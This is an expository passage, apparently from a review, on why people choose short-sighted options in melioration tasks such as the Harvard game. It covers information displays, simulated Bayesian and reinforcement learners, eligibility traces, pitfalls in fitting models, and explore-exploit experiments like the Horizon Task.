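Even with the strong hint, only three of the 12 people came close to the maximum, and two kept to the tempting option. Impatience could explain this, but the hint gave only the direction of the later effect, not its size, so players still had to find out whether the effect was worth an extra two seconds per choice. Some who went against their instructions said they didn't fully believe them, or that their own results seemed to contradict them. Several others could state a reasonable rule afterwards but had broken it on more than a quarter of their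 final choices. Herrnstein and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the experiment favoured a cognitive or a motivational explanation.

Stillwell and Tunney (2012) report in *Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities* that a similar hint made no difference in a 1996 experiment by Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin. They also describe the improvement in Herrnstein and colleagues' experiment as brief, but only the weaker hint had a brief effect. The share of far-sighted choices in that group fell from 42 per cent in the first two thirds of the session to 27 per cent in the last third, while the group with the strong hint stayed at 60 per cent throughout.

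### Payoffs that vary in size or in chance

Players may also find it harder to detect how their choices affect later payoffs when chance decides each reward. Across four experiments, Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice*, found that people favoured the far-sighted option when choices changed the size of the payoffs, but the short-sighted option when choices changed the probability of a payoff. Unrewarded practice could overcome this short-sighted preference.

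A calculation for the Harvard game with two-cent rewards shows how much harder the task is when rewards are probabilistic. The tempting option's immediate advantage is a third of a reward on average. If half of the last ten choices were far-sighted, a player would need about 16 tries of each option for this advantage to exceed two standard errors. But one extra far-sighted choice among the last ten raises the chance of a reward by only 1/15. To detect that by the same standard, the player would need more than 400 tries at each of two neighbouring allocations, which together exceed a whole session of 800 choices. If each payoff were instead a fixed amount that grew with the number of recent far-sighted choices, a single comparison could be enough.

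A player could learn more quickly from uncertain rewards by pressing each button 30 times in a row, ignoring the first ten results of each run, and comparing the rest. The far-sighted button would give a reward on about two thirds of those remaining trials and the tempting one on about a third. Few people would think of doing this while every choice counted, but players lose nothing by experimenting during unrewarded practice, which may be why the practice helped.

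Neth and colleagues tried to supply the missing information directly. Thirty students played 800 trials of the probabilistic game, in three groups of ten. One group saw only the result of each choice and their total winnings. The other two also saw a forecast every ten trials, comparing their expected winnings if they carried on as before with what the best strategy would earn. The forecast covered the next 20 trials for one group and the rest of the session for the other.

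| Group | Average winnings | Far-sighted choices | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $7.27 | 37.8% | 9.2 points |
| Next 20 trials | $7.81 | 46.3% | 20.0 points |
| Rest of the session | $8.18 | 55.2% | 28.6 points |

The averages did not differ statistically significantly, but the players who saw forecasts varied much more. Three of the ten who saw forecasts for the whole session found the best strategy within about 80 trials and took the far-sighted option on more than 90 per cent of their choices. Once players in any group settled on that option, they rarely went back. We would expect them to go back more often if they understood the trade-off but found the tempting button hard to resist.

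Neth and colleagues conclude that the tendency to take the tempting option is persistent. This describes the behavior fairly, but the experiment is weak evidence that people prefer immediate rewards. The forecasts showed players that a better strategy existed but not what it was. Players' decisions to stay with a button or switch depended mostly on whether they had won on the last trial or two, which suggests that many never connected their earlier choices with their present chances of winning.

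### Four schedules with the same players

Li and colleagues scanned 46 people's brains while they played matching shoulders, rising optimum, flat returns and a fourth schedule with random rewards. After each choice, the height of a bar on the screen showed the reward. Everyone made 125 choices on matching shoulders, followed without warning by 125 on rising optimum. In a separate task, they made 125 choices on flat returns, then 125 with random rewards. The table compares what players did with what each strategy predicts.

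| Schedule | A's share under the next-step strategy | A's share under the long-run strategy | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching shoulders | About 33% | About 33% | Stayed near 33% |
| Rising optimum | About 33% | 100% | Mostly near 33%, but individuals varied widely |
| Flat returns | About 40% | Any share | About 40% |
| Random rewards | Any share | Any share | About 50% |

The rising optimum is the only one of the four that tests foresight, because in the others following immediate payoffs does not reduce the long-run payoff. The change from about 40 per cent on flat returns to an even split with random rewards suggests that immediate payoffs attracted the players, but a far-sighted player had no reason to resist them there.

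On the rising optimum, rewards fell by about 60 per cent when the schedule changed. Players at first chose A more often, which was the right direction, but then drifted back to the crossing point. Short-sighted players would end up there, but so could players who stopped searching too early, since reaching the best allocation took about 20 presses of A in a row. The players had also just made 125 choices on a schedule where choosing A about one third of the time was best. We therefore can't tell whether those who returned to the crossing point were unwilling to wait for a higher reward or didn't know that one would follow.

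Li and colleagues also fitted a simple learning model to the choices. The model keeps a running value for each button. After every choice, the value of the chosen button moves part of the way towards the reward just received, and the button with the higher value is more likely to be chosen next. The model does not represent the effect of a choice on later payoffs, yet the correlation between predicted and actual choices was between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four schedules, and between 0.95 and 0.99 for a variant with a different choice rule.

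These figures do not strongly support short-sightedness, because the correlation was 0.97 even with random rewards, where there is no foresight to detect. One reason it was so high is that Li and colleagues fitted the model to each person and then compared averages, not individual choices. They grouped the choices by the model's predicted probability of A and checked how often people chose A in each group. Suppose the model predicts A with a probability of 40 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another, and people choose A at exactly those rates. The correlation is then perfect, although someone who used the model to guess individual choices would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

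A model of this kind can also fit a far-sighted player. In the Harvard game, someone who has settled on the far-sighted option wins on two thirds of trials, so that option's running value is about 0.67. The model doesn't update the value of an unchosen option, so the tempting option keeps the value it had when the player last chose it. That value is about 0.33 if the last choice came during a long run of tempting choices. The model therefore predicts that the player will keep choosing the far-sighted option, even though the tempting option would now win every time. So a good fit shows that recent rewards can predict what people do next, but not whether they were looking ahead when they found their strategy.

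### Cues to the state and to payoff growth

If people stay at the crossing point because they can't see how the payoffs change, a better display should help. In Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, the task is "Farming on Mars", where players choose between two robots that produce oxygen. A later study with the same task used payoffs, apart from some random noise, of

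short-term robot: 900 + 100h

long-term robot: 400 + 100h

where h is the number of long-term choices among the last ten. An output of 1,100 can therefore come from the short-term robot at h = 2 or from the long-term robot at h = 7. A player who can't tell these states apart may conclude that the robots are about equally good, or that their output is erratic. Gureckis and Love gave some players visual cues that indicated the state, and these helped them resist the short-term robot.

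A cue of this kind does not change the payoffs or their timing, so its benefit is evidence that players had lacked knowledge. But the cue has to be informative enough. In a companion paper, *Learning in noise* (Gureckis and Love, 2009), people weighted some information about the state more heavily than other information, as a reinforcement-learning model predicts. In Herrnstein and colleagues' first experiment, players saw an arrow that showed the share of recent choices but were not told what it meant, and it had no significant effect on the final half of the session.

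Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, tested cues on a rising-optimum schedule with 141 students in three equal groups. After ten practice trials, each student made 100 choices for money. In this version, always pressing B was the best policy, and the payoffs crossed when players pressed A about three quarters of the time. The first group saw only the latest payoff and the running total. The second also saw up to 20 of their previous choices and payoffs in a single sequence. The third saw this history split by button, with each button's payoffs next to it.

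In each of the first two groups, nearly 60 per cent of students mainly followed melioration. In the third, only about 25 per cent did, and about 55 per cent mainly followed the best strategy. Students near the crossing point typically scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 12,000 for those who stayed with B.

The second and third groups had the same facts on the screen, so the improvement came from how the display arranged them. The split display let students see A's payoffs fall as they kept pressing A, and B's rise as they kept pressing B, which seems unlikely to have made anyone more patient. The result also shows that giving people the relevant information isn't enough if they still have to sort it themselves. The split display may have worked partly by hinting that the trend in each button's payoffs was important, but that would still have changed what students knew.

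Information about another player can help or mislead. Ortmann and Luhmann (2023), in *Social Learning from Incomplete Information in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, had 72 students make 175 choices each in Farming on Mars. Each student also saw partial information about a partner, which was actually a simple computer program. Some partners took the long-term robot 95 per cent of the time, and the others switched robots on three quarters of trials. Half the students saw their partner's rewards and half saw only whether the partner had switched, but none saw which robot the partner chose.

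Overall, students chose the long-term robot on 29 per cent of trials. Those who saw the good partner's rewards chose it on about 44 per cent. They could see someone earning nearly 1,400 units per trial, compared with about 900 for always choosing the short-term robot, so they had reason to look for something better. Those who saw only how rarely the good partner switched chose the long-term robot on 16 per cent. They switched less themselves, and so probably had less chance to discover what the other robot could earn them.

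### The same trade-off in different forms

In Farming on Mars, a short-term choice gains 500 units now but loses 100 on each of the next ten trials. The total loss is twice the gain, as it is with the waiting times, the coin values and the two-cent rewards, so the threshold discount factor is again about 0.87. The table shows how often people chose the far-sighted option. The figures for Herrnstein and colleagues are from the last half of the paid trials, and the others are from whole sessions.

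| Experiment | What choices changed | People | Far-sighted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrnstein and colleagues, fourth experiment, gains | Waiting time | 32 | 15% |
| Ortmann and Luhmann, good partner's switching shown | Units of oxygen | 18 | 16% |
| Herrnstein and colleagues, third experiment | Waiting time | 24 | 22% |
| Neth and colleagues, no forecast | Chance of two cents | 10 | 38% |
| Ortmann and Luhmann, good partner's rewards shown | Units of oxygen | 18 | 44% |
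| Neth and colleagues, forecast for the whole session | Chance of two cents | 10 | 55% |
| Herrnstein and colleagues, third experiment | Coin value | 20 | 69% |

If everyone had understood the schedules and made few mistakes, we could infer from these shares what proportion of people had discount factors above 0.87. That proportion is very unlikely to have varied from about one in seven to more than two in three among students and other volunteers at American universities. Differences in trial length could explain some of the variation in the shares, because people who discount by the second give less weight to the tenth trial ahead when trials are longer. But they can't explain the difference between Ortmann and Luhmann's groups, who played at the same pace.

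Random noise in the payoffs doesn't explain the pattern either. The noise in Ortmann and Luhmann's version was small enough that two or three comparisons could reveal the effect of a single choice, yet their students still chose the tempting robot most of the time. So people who aren't looking for the later effect can miss it even when it is easy to detect in principle.

### A version that most people learn

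Stillwell and Tunney made the later effect visible by separating it from the immediate reward. Players had 150 "game units" per session. The far-sighted button gave 5 points and the tempting one gave 10, but each tempting choice increased the number of units used by that choice and the next nine, so the session ended sooner. The screen displayed points and units separately. Always choosing the far-sighted button earned 750 points, compared with 530 for always choosing the tempting one. Players could earn the maximum of 765 by switching to the tempting button near the end.

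In the first experiment, 49 people played eight sessions each. They chose the far-sighted button more and more often, and increasingly switched to the tempting one when ten or fewer units remained. By the last session, most people chose roughly as a planner would. A second experiment with 48 people had the same result.

The switch at the end is the best evidence of planning in these experiments, though it has other possible explanations. The bar that displayed the remaining units turned red at ten, which may have prompted players to try something different. They could also have learned to switch by trial and error over the eight sessions, but this seems unlikely, because a perfectly timed switch raised the score by only 2 per cent.

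About half the players earned money for each point, and the rest received a fixed payment. The payment method made no detectable difference to their choices, so a lack of incentive is probably not why people choose the tempting option. Between sessions, players answered questions about how many units a given choice would use up. Those who knew that the tempting button usually increased this number tended to choose better in the next session. In the second experiment, just asking these questions early led to more far-sighted choices.

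Players could choose well without fully understanding the schedule. One question described someone who had pressed the tempting button 20 times and then the far-sighted one three times. Pressing the tempting button next would keep the loss at 2.4 units, because the new choice would replace an older tempting one in the ten-choice history. In the first experiment, the players who went on to choose well were more likely to give the wrong answer of 2.6. They seem to have relied on a simpler rule, that the tempting button always makes things worse, which is false in this case but leads to good choices.

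However, Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021) found in *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* that people did poorly in tasks of this general kind even when they had complete information. They conclude that the cause is a behavioural difficulty rather than rational learning in an uncertain environment, which is the explanation Sims and colleagues give for the Harvard game. If they are right, some players know that their choices affect later payoffs but consider only the immediate one. Stillwell and Tunney's display may have helped these players as well as those who lacked this knowledge, because both could see immediately that a tempting choice would reduce later payoffs, without working it out.

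## Simulated learners and fitted models

Someone who wants to earn as much as possible in the Harvard game might still come to prefer the tempting button if they have to learn the schedule by playing. To test this, Sims and colleagues had students play the game and then calculated what an ideal statistical learner would have concluded from each student's results.

### Twelve students

Each of the 12 students made 800 choices for two-cent rewards. They knew that their winnings depended on their choices and could range from about $5 to $11, but not how the choices affected the winnings. On average they took the far-sighted option 46.4 per cent of the time and won $7.72, with individual winnings between $6.42 and $9.92. The average rate was close to what coin tossing would produce, but individual students differed widely. Seven leaned significantly towards the tempting option, three leaned significantly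 towards the far-sighted one, and two had no clear preference. The group's average did not change significantly during the session, although at least two students moved towards the far-sighted option.

### A learner that has to discover the schedule

The simulated learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate schedule, then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each schedule predicts the rewards. It has to infer the history window, the grouping of histories into states, and the chances of reward.

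The history window, w, is the number of past choices that affect the present reward. The learner initially gives equal probability to each value of w from 0 to 10.

With a window of ten, there are 1,024 possible sequences of recent choices, more than the number of trials in the session. A learner that treated each sequence as a separate case would therefore have almost nothing to generalise from. All sequences with the same number of far-sighted choices are equivalent, which leaves only 11 states, but the learner starts without this information and has to consider every possible grouping of sequences into states, f. Its prior favours groupings with few states, because a new sequence is more likely to join a group that already contains more sequences. If the learner has sorted nine sequences into groups of six and three, the tenth joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller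 with probability 0.3, and starts a new group with probability 0.1.

The chance of reward, θ, can differ for each button in each state, and the learner initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a button has won 12 times and lost 8 times in some state, the learner estimates its θ in that state as 13/22, or about 0.59.

Bayes' rule combines the three unknowns. If X is the record of choices and rewards,

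p(θ, f, w | X) ∝ p(X | θ, f, w) · p(θ | f, w) · p(f | w) · p(w).

The first term on the right measures how well a schedule predicts the record, and the other three make up the prior. There are far too many groupings for an exact calculation, so Sims and colleagues approximated the result with random samples. The learner compared 11 policies by their long-run return, which it predicted as the average reward over the next 100 choices. The policies ranged from never taking the far-sighted option to always taking it.

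For roughly the first 200 trials, a window of 0 was the most probable because a simple schedule explained the short record well enough. Even after 800 trials, the evidence did not establish that the window was 10.

A learner that believes past choices don't matter can conclude that the worse button is better. Suppose a student has pressed the two buttons equally often, and the tempting one has won about two times in three and the far-sighted one about one time in three. If these chances were fixed, always pressing the tempting button would earn $10.67 and always pressing the far-sighted one $5.33, but the true amounts are reversed. Her mistaken forecast also fits what she knows about the possible winnings.

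For about half the students, the evidence after 400 trials made always choosing the tempting option look like the best long-run policy and always choosing the far-sighted option look like the worst. The student who made the fewest far-sighted choices and the one who made the most were both doing nearly as well as possible, given what each had seen.

Sims and colleagues also checked whether students with better evidence for the far-sighted option chose it more often over the next 100 trials. For most of the session, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9. This suggests that the students responded to their evidence, but habit could also produce such a correlation. A student who presses the far-sighted button in long runs, for any reason, will collect better evidence for it and then keep pressing it out of habit.

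Sims and colleagues conclude that melioration can be a rational response to uncertainty. At the least, they show that a player who wants the highest total can make tempting choices after drawing a reasonable but false conclusion from the results so far.

### How much depends on the prior

The learner progresses slowly partly because its prior gives the true grouping of histories the same probability as any other grouping into states of the same sizes, and there are more than 10⁸⁰⁰ of those. People probably don't start with so few expectations. Sims and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to assume that relationships are straight lines with an upward slope, an assumption that would be correct in this game.

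A learner might assume that each far-sighted choice among the last ten raises the chance of reward by the same amount, and that the tempting button adds a fixed bonus. She then only has to find out whether the total effect of ten far-sighted choices (actually 2/3) is larger than the bonus (actually 1/3). If she chooses each button by coin toss, her estimate of the difference has a standard error of about 0.16 after 400 trials. The true difference of 1/3 is just over two standard errors, so she will probably know by the middle of the session that the far-sighted button is better in the long run. The Bayesian learner needs more than 20,000 coin-toss choices to reach the same conclusion, which would take about 19 hours at the students' pace.

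This comparison favours the first learner, which already knows that the window is ten. Sims and colleagues simulated another learner that knew that the number of recent far-sighted choices mattered, but not how far back to count. Its prediction error still took several thousand trials to approach zero. But a learner can rank two policies correctly long before its predictions are accurate. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that other priors would give different results and that people might outperform their model.

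The model does correctly predict what helps people. It learns about a hundred times faster with a window of five instead of ten, and indicators of the state also help, in line with the experiments by Herrnstein and colleagues and by Gureckis and Love. These results support the idea that the game is hard to learn, but they don't show that people learn it the way the model does.

### Whether the players explored well

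Sims and colleagues say that they mainly assess whether the students' choices were rational given what they had observed, not whether the students explored well. This limitation matters because players' choices determine what they observe, so someone who explores poorly in the early trials may later have good reason to believe something false.

To address this, Sims and colleagues let 24 simulated learners make their own choices, and these also came to favour the tempting option. But the learners picked policies according to their estimated value, with some randomness, and never pressed a button just to learn from the result. The researchers used this shortcut because calculating the best way to explore was infeasible. A player who wants the highest total over 800 trials should sometimes press a button just to learn from it early on, as Ben does on a bandit he doesn't yet know.

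How a learner explores greatly affects how quickly it learns the schedule. In further simulations, learners that took the tempting option on 75 per cent of trials, or the far-sighted option on 75 per cent, learned more slowly than learners that chose at random. Mostly taking the far-sighted option is misleading because the tempting option then wins almost every time the learner tries it. Repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss also slowed learning.

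The only rule that helped was to repeat the previous choice with probability 0.75, whatever its result. With this rule, a learner could form an accurate picture of the task in about as many trials as the students had. Its last ten choices are all the same on 7.5 per cent of trials, compared with 0.2 per cent for a learner that picks either button with equal probability. It therefore gets much more data on what happens when a player keeps pressing one button.

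Sims and colleagues point out that nothing in the game prompts players to try long runs. But a player who suspects that past choices matter has an obvious reason to try a run of each button, and this costs little compared with the $5.33 at stake. Their analysis makes the students' beliefs look reasonable, but it doesn't show that an ideal long-run player would have kept choosing the tempting option for the whole session.

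Otto and colleagues found in 2012 that people who scored higher on impulsivity took the tempting option more often. Exploration could also explain this result. Sims and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may vary their choices more, so they see fewer long runs of the same choice and learn less, even if they care just as much about later rewards.

Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues make a similar argument about monkeys in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*. They argue that monkeys in a foraging task depart from matching because they learn over several timescales at once, which is useful when payoffs may change without warning. These departures look like failures when payoffs are stable, because matching can then maximise reward in the task.

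### Learners that overlook the state

Simpler learners also show that a long-run aim is not enough. Sakai and Fukai simulated several on the two-button machine, with no record of the last press. Four of the learning rules ended up earning 25 cents a press, as Carl does. A fifth, Q-learning, keeps a running value for each button and usually chooses the button with the higher value. When it chose with little randomness, it ended up pressing only B, which earns 40 cents. The learners' choices therefore depended on the details of the learning rule as well as on what they were trying to earn.

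One of the four rules that led to matching was actor-critic learning. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat choices that turn out better than the estimate. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) shows that such learners settle on matching even on schedules where another policy earns more, although the difference is often small in practice.

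Sakai and Fukai then gave actor-critic learners a harder task, in which the chance of reward depended on the present choice and the previous two. One learner kept track of both previous choices, another of only the last one, and another of neither. The most a learner can earn is about 0.90 rewards per trial if it tracks both choices, 0.77 if it tracks only the last one, and 0.64 if it tracks neither. The learner that tracked both reached its maximum, but the other two fell short of theirs. A learner that overlooks part of the state therefore can't carry out the best policy, and it also fails to find the best of the policies it can carry out.

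The successful learner uses both the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state, but Ana would do just as well on this task. With the published reward chances, choosing the option with the better immediate chance leads to the repeating pattern AABB, which earns 0.90 and is also the best long-run policy. The simulation therefore shows that knowing the state matters, but it can't show whether a player looks beyond the next reward.

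A learner's discount factor may make no difference if the learner doesn't distinguish between states. Actor-critic learners and Q-learners typically add the discounted value of the next state to the reward they have just received. A learner that recognises only one state adds the same amount whichever button it pressed, so raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.99 doesn't favour either button.

### Memory traces

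A learner that doesn't plan can also look far-sighted. Many learning models include an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recent choices that lets a reward strengthen several of them. If the trace fades by a factor λ per trial, a reward gives full credit to the current choice, a fraction λ of that credit to the previous choice, λ² to the one before that, and so on.

Suppose a player in the Harvard game learns in this way, without knowing the schedule or considering the future. The trace passes part of the later benefit of each far-sighted choice back to that choice. If she varies her choices independently of the past, the far-sighted button earns more credit on average when

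(1/15)(λ + λ² + … + λ¹⁰) > 1/3.

This condition is the same as the one for a planner with discount factor γ, so the threshold is again just under 0.87. A learner with a long enough trace can therefore come to prefer the far-sighted button without predicting any later reward.

Learning this way is slow because the trace also passes back random gains and losses from the trials in between. With λ = 0.95, a player who chose by coin toss would need well over 1,000 choices before the average difference in credit exceeded two standard errors.

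In 2007, Bogacz and colleagues applied this idea to people, using a game in which the best long-run strategy differed from the one with the highest immediate return. The time between choices affected how people played, and a learning model whose traces lasted over several choices could explain the effect.

Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, separated trace length from discounting. Players saw three pairs of shapes in an irregular order. In the first pair, the right choice earned a point immediately. In the second, neither choice earned an immediate point, but choosing shape C instead of D earned one when the third pair next came up, whichever shape the player chose then. The delay averaged three trials. Choices did not affect which pair came next, so predicting the next state did not help players learn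 to choose C.

All the simulated learners in this task had a discount factor of 0.5. Among learners that were otherwise alike, those with a long trace (λ = 0.5) learned to choose C, while those with a short trace (λ = 0.01) did not. A choice made three trials before a reward receives an eighth of the credit with the long trace and only a millionth with the short one. An experimenter who looked only at the choices might mistake the effect of a short trace for impatience. A long trace was not enough by itself, because other learners with λ = 0.5 that either adjusted very slowly or chose almost at random learned to choose neither C nor the shape that gave an immediate reward.

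The human results are less clear. Nine of the 40 people met the criterion for having learned to choose C, but eight met the same criterion for D, which never earned anything, so some of the apparent learning could be due to chance. When Hirata and colleagues explained the task's structure to ten other people, without saying which shape was which, all ten learned to choose C.

Other studies provide stronger evidence that people use traces. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, models with traces fitted people's choices better than models without them, including two that planned ahead. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* used reaction times to estimate both how far ahead people's predictions reached and how long their traces lasted. Estimates of λ ranged from about 0.64 to 0.79. Reaction times show how strongly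 people expect an event, so they may help to separate these two quantities, which are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

### Parameters that stand in for one another

Researchers often fit a learning model to each person's choices and interpret the resulting numbers as psychological traits. In the Harvard game, choice noise can hide the discount factor completely. Most models describe noise by an inverse temperature, β, which is 0 for random choice and increases as choices follow the estimated values more closely. For a player who knows the schedule and sees no end to the game,

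log odds of a far-sighted choice = β × [(1/15)(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰) − 1/3].

The right-hand side is the same on every trial, so the choices determine only the product. The table gives combinations that exactly fit two players, who take the far-sighted option on 40 per cent and 60 per cent of trials respectively.

| Far-sighted choices | Discount factor | Inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1.2 |
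| 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 1.4 |

The first player's choices show only that the discount factor is below the threshold, and they show this only if the player knows the schedule. If a program outputs a discount factor of 0.5 for this player, that figure must come from its starting values, its prior or some other assumption.

Different combinations of learning rate and noise can also produce similar choices. The learning rate, α, sets how far an option's running value moves towards each new reward. One extra reward changes the log odds of choosing that option again by α × β, which is 0.5 both for α = 0.1 with β = 5 and for α = 0.5 with β = 1. The two combinations differ in how long this effect lasts. After five more choices of the same option, 59 per cent of it remains when α = 0.1, but only 3 per cent when α = 0.5. This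 difference is hard to detect when a player switches often or makes few choices.

Habitual repetition can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose a player has no preference between the buttons but repeats her last press 95 per cent of the time. Over 800 trials, the standard deviation of her share of far-sighted choices is about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for someone who tosses a coin each time. Sims and colleagues tested for preferences with a binomial test, which assumes that choices are independent. About half of such players would appear to have a significant preference on that test. Some of the ten students with significant preferences may therefore only have been slow to switch buttons.

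Habit can also look like learning from rewards. During a long run of far-sighted choices, the chance of winning rises to two thirds, so a player who continues out of habit seems to be responding to her success. Modellers can allow for this by giving a bonus to the option the player chose last time. The model in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* has two such bonuses, one for repeating a choice and one for pressing the same key again.

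### Checking a fit on simulated data

Parameter recovery tests whether fitting a model can identify the parameters that produced a player's choices. The researcher simulates players with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. In the Harvard game, this would reveal the problem in the table, because simulated players with discount factors of 0 and 0.8 could receive the same estimate.

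*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* demonstrates the method on a bandit with winning chances of 0.2 and 0.8. With 1,000 choices per simulated player, the estimates of learning rate and inverse temperature were fairly accurate, but less so when the inverse temperature was below 1 or above 10. In another simulation, the players slightly preferred the left button. A model that left out this preference gave poor estimates of both parameters, and adding it made them much more accurate. Choices in this task don't affect later payoffs, so the results don't show that discount factors can be estimated accurately in tasks where they do.

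Even a model that accurately recovers the parameters of simulated players may do worse with real ones, because the simulated players follow the model exactly. If real players don't know that their choices affect later payoffs, a planning model that assumes they do may estimate a low discount factor for them, even if they are patient. Simulating only players who know about this effect would not reveal the error.

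Model recovery tests whether the fitting procedure can identify which model produced the data. The researcher simulates players from each model, fits every model to every simulated player, and counts how often the model that generated the data is selected. In *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, the most complicated model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and a tendency to repeat choices. When this model generated the data, it was selected with probability 0.47, while a simpler model with a single learning rate was selected with probability 0.37. The main analysis therefore left out the complicated model. Leaving it out avoids interpreting a distinction the data can't support, but it doesn't show that people have only one learning rate.

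How often a model wins a comparison on data it generated can differ greatly from how likely it is to have generated the data when it wins. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* compared five models on simulated bandit tasks, including one that chose at random and one that combined learning from rewards with habit. When choices were noisy, the random model always won on its own data, but it also won on much of the data from other models. Assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand, a win for the random model meant only a 54 per cent probability that it had generated the data. The combined model won on only 30 per cent of its own data, but when it won, it had generated the data 97 per cent of the time. The comparison identified the correct model considerably more often when the simulated choices were less noisy.

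A test of foresight could have the same asymmetry, with noise making planners look like simpler players. A person may therefore have planned even if a planning model does worse in the comparison.

### Good fits and missing rivals

Model comparison can favour short-sightedness even when the data provide no evidence for or against it. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises each additional parameter by the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about 6.7 for 800 choices. Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.8 takes the far-sighted option on 40 per cent of trials. A short-sighted model fits her choices as well as a model with an adjustable discount factor, and its simplicity gives it a 6.7-point advantage. The short-sighted model would also be favoured with any number of such players.

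A model comparison also can't test a model that nobody included. If a planning model fits choices in the Harvard game better than a model without a memory trace, the player may have planned or may only have credited earlier choices for later payoffs. A simple model's failure doesn't prove planning either. Li and colleagues report that a simple actor-critic model did not capture the response to a sudden change of payoff schedule, but such a model could also fail because players noticed the change and began to explore.

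Flexible learning models make it harder to tell short-sighted from far-sighted choice. According to Sims and colleagues, reinforcement-learning models can produce anything from always choosing the tempting option to strongly preferring the far-sighted one, depending on their parameters and whether they include traces. If a model can fit both short-sighted and far-sighted players, a good fit doesn't show whether a player has foresight. A fitted parameter would be informative only if it had a distinct effect on behaviour in the task.

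A more informative test is to find a pattern that the rival models predict differently, then simulate the fitted models to see which reproduces it. In the Harvard game, a planner who does not discount future rewards switches to the tempting button for the last five trials if she knows when the session will end. A player who prefers the far-sighted button because of a long memory trace has no reason to switch, since what she has learned does not depend on the number of trials left. The two could make identical choices for the first 795 trials, so a score based on the whole session would give little weight to the five that distinguish them.

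## Experiments that change the future and hold the present payoff fixed

Switching to the tempting button at the end of a Harvard game is good evidence of foresight, but it can happen only once per session. Experimenters can observe hundreds of endings from one person by running many short games and announcing how long each will last.

Experimenters then compare choices in two situations with the same present payoffs and past results but different futures. A short-sighted player such as Ana should choose the same option in both, or the same mixture of options if her choices are noisy. If a player's choices differ systematically, something about the future has probably influenced them. A liking for one button can't explain the difference, because it applies equally in both situations. Econometricians usually have to assume this kind of exclusion restriction, but an experimenter can build it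 into the task.

A player who doesn't react is harder to interpret, because the cause could be indifference to later rewards, failure to plan, ignorance or noise. Even Ben won't react if the same option is still best.

### Why information is a future benefit

In a bandit task, a choice affects later payoffs only through what the player learns from it, and this information is worth more when more choices remain. Suppose a visitor has nine meals left in a town. Each new restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her, and is worth the same each time she returns. The best restaurant she has found so far is worth 7.

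A new restaurant is worth 5 on average, so if she tries one instead of going back to the 7, she should expect to lose 2 tonight. But it has a 30 per cent chance of being better than the 7, by 1.5 on average, and she could then eat there for the rest of her stay. This adds an expected 0.45 to each later meal. Over eight later meals the expected gain is 3.6, which is more than 2, so she should try it. With only four meals left, including tonight's, the expected gain would be 1.35, and she should go back to the 7.

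In general, if the best restaurant so far is worth b (at least 5), trying a new one costs b − 5 tonight and adds (10 − b)²/20 to each later meal. With n meals left, including tonight's, a visitor who doesn't discount should try a new restaurant when

b < 10√n / (1 + √n).

This threshold is 5 with one meal left, 5.9 with two, 6.7 with four and 7.5 with nine. A next-step visitor's threshold is always 5.

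Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019), in *Sources of suboptimality in a minimalistic explore–exploit task*, gave people a choice of this kind, between trying something new and returning to the best option so far. People explored more when more time was left and when their best reward so far was lower. The first effect is evidence of foresight, but the second is not, since a player who considers only the next step would also explore more when the best reward so far was low.

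However, the reward people were willing to settle for depended on the proportion of the sequence that remained, whereas under the best rule it depends only on the number of choices left. With four meals left, the threshold should be 6.7 whether the whole stay was five meals or 20. People who go by the proportion will set a higher threshold in the five-meal stay, because most of it is still ahead. They take the future into account, but probably by roughly judging how far along they are.

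### The Horizon Task

In the restaurant problem, the best reward so far depends on the player's own earlier choices. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, which avoids this dependence. Thirty-one students each played 320 games with pairs of slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two machines' averages differed by 4 to 30 points.

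The experimenters dictated the first four choices of each game. In half the conditions the player saw two results from each machine, and in the other half one result from one machine and three from the other. The player then had either one free choice or six, and the display showed which from the start. All the results stayed on the screen, so players did not have to remember them.

The analysis used only the first free choice. After that, players' own choices determine what they know, and they usually know most about the machine that has paid best. A preference for the less familiar machine is then hard to tell apart from a preference for lower rewards.

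A player learns more by choosing the machine she has seen once than the one she has seen three times. A second result reduces the standard error of a machine's average from 8 points to 5.7, while a fourth reduces it from 4.6 to 4. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, this knowledge is useful when she has six choices left but not when she has one. The experimenter can also use the one-choice games to measure how much a player likes or dislikes unfamiliar options in general, and subtract this from her choices in the longer games.

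With six choices left, players chose the less familiar machine more often. They took it about half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. To make up for a loss of 8 points, the information would have to add 1.6 points to each of the five remaining choices. The preference for information rose in 25 of the 30 players analyzed, and it was larger than in a simulated player who made the best possible choices. So players reacted to the future, but we can't infer a discount factor from the size of the reaction, because even a player who gives later rewards full weight should have reacted less.

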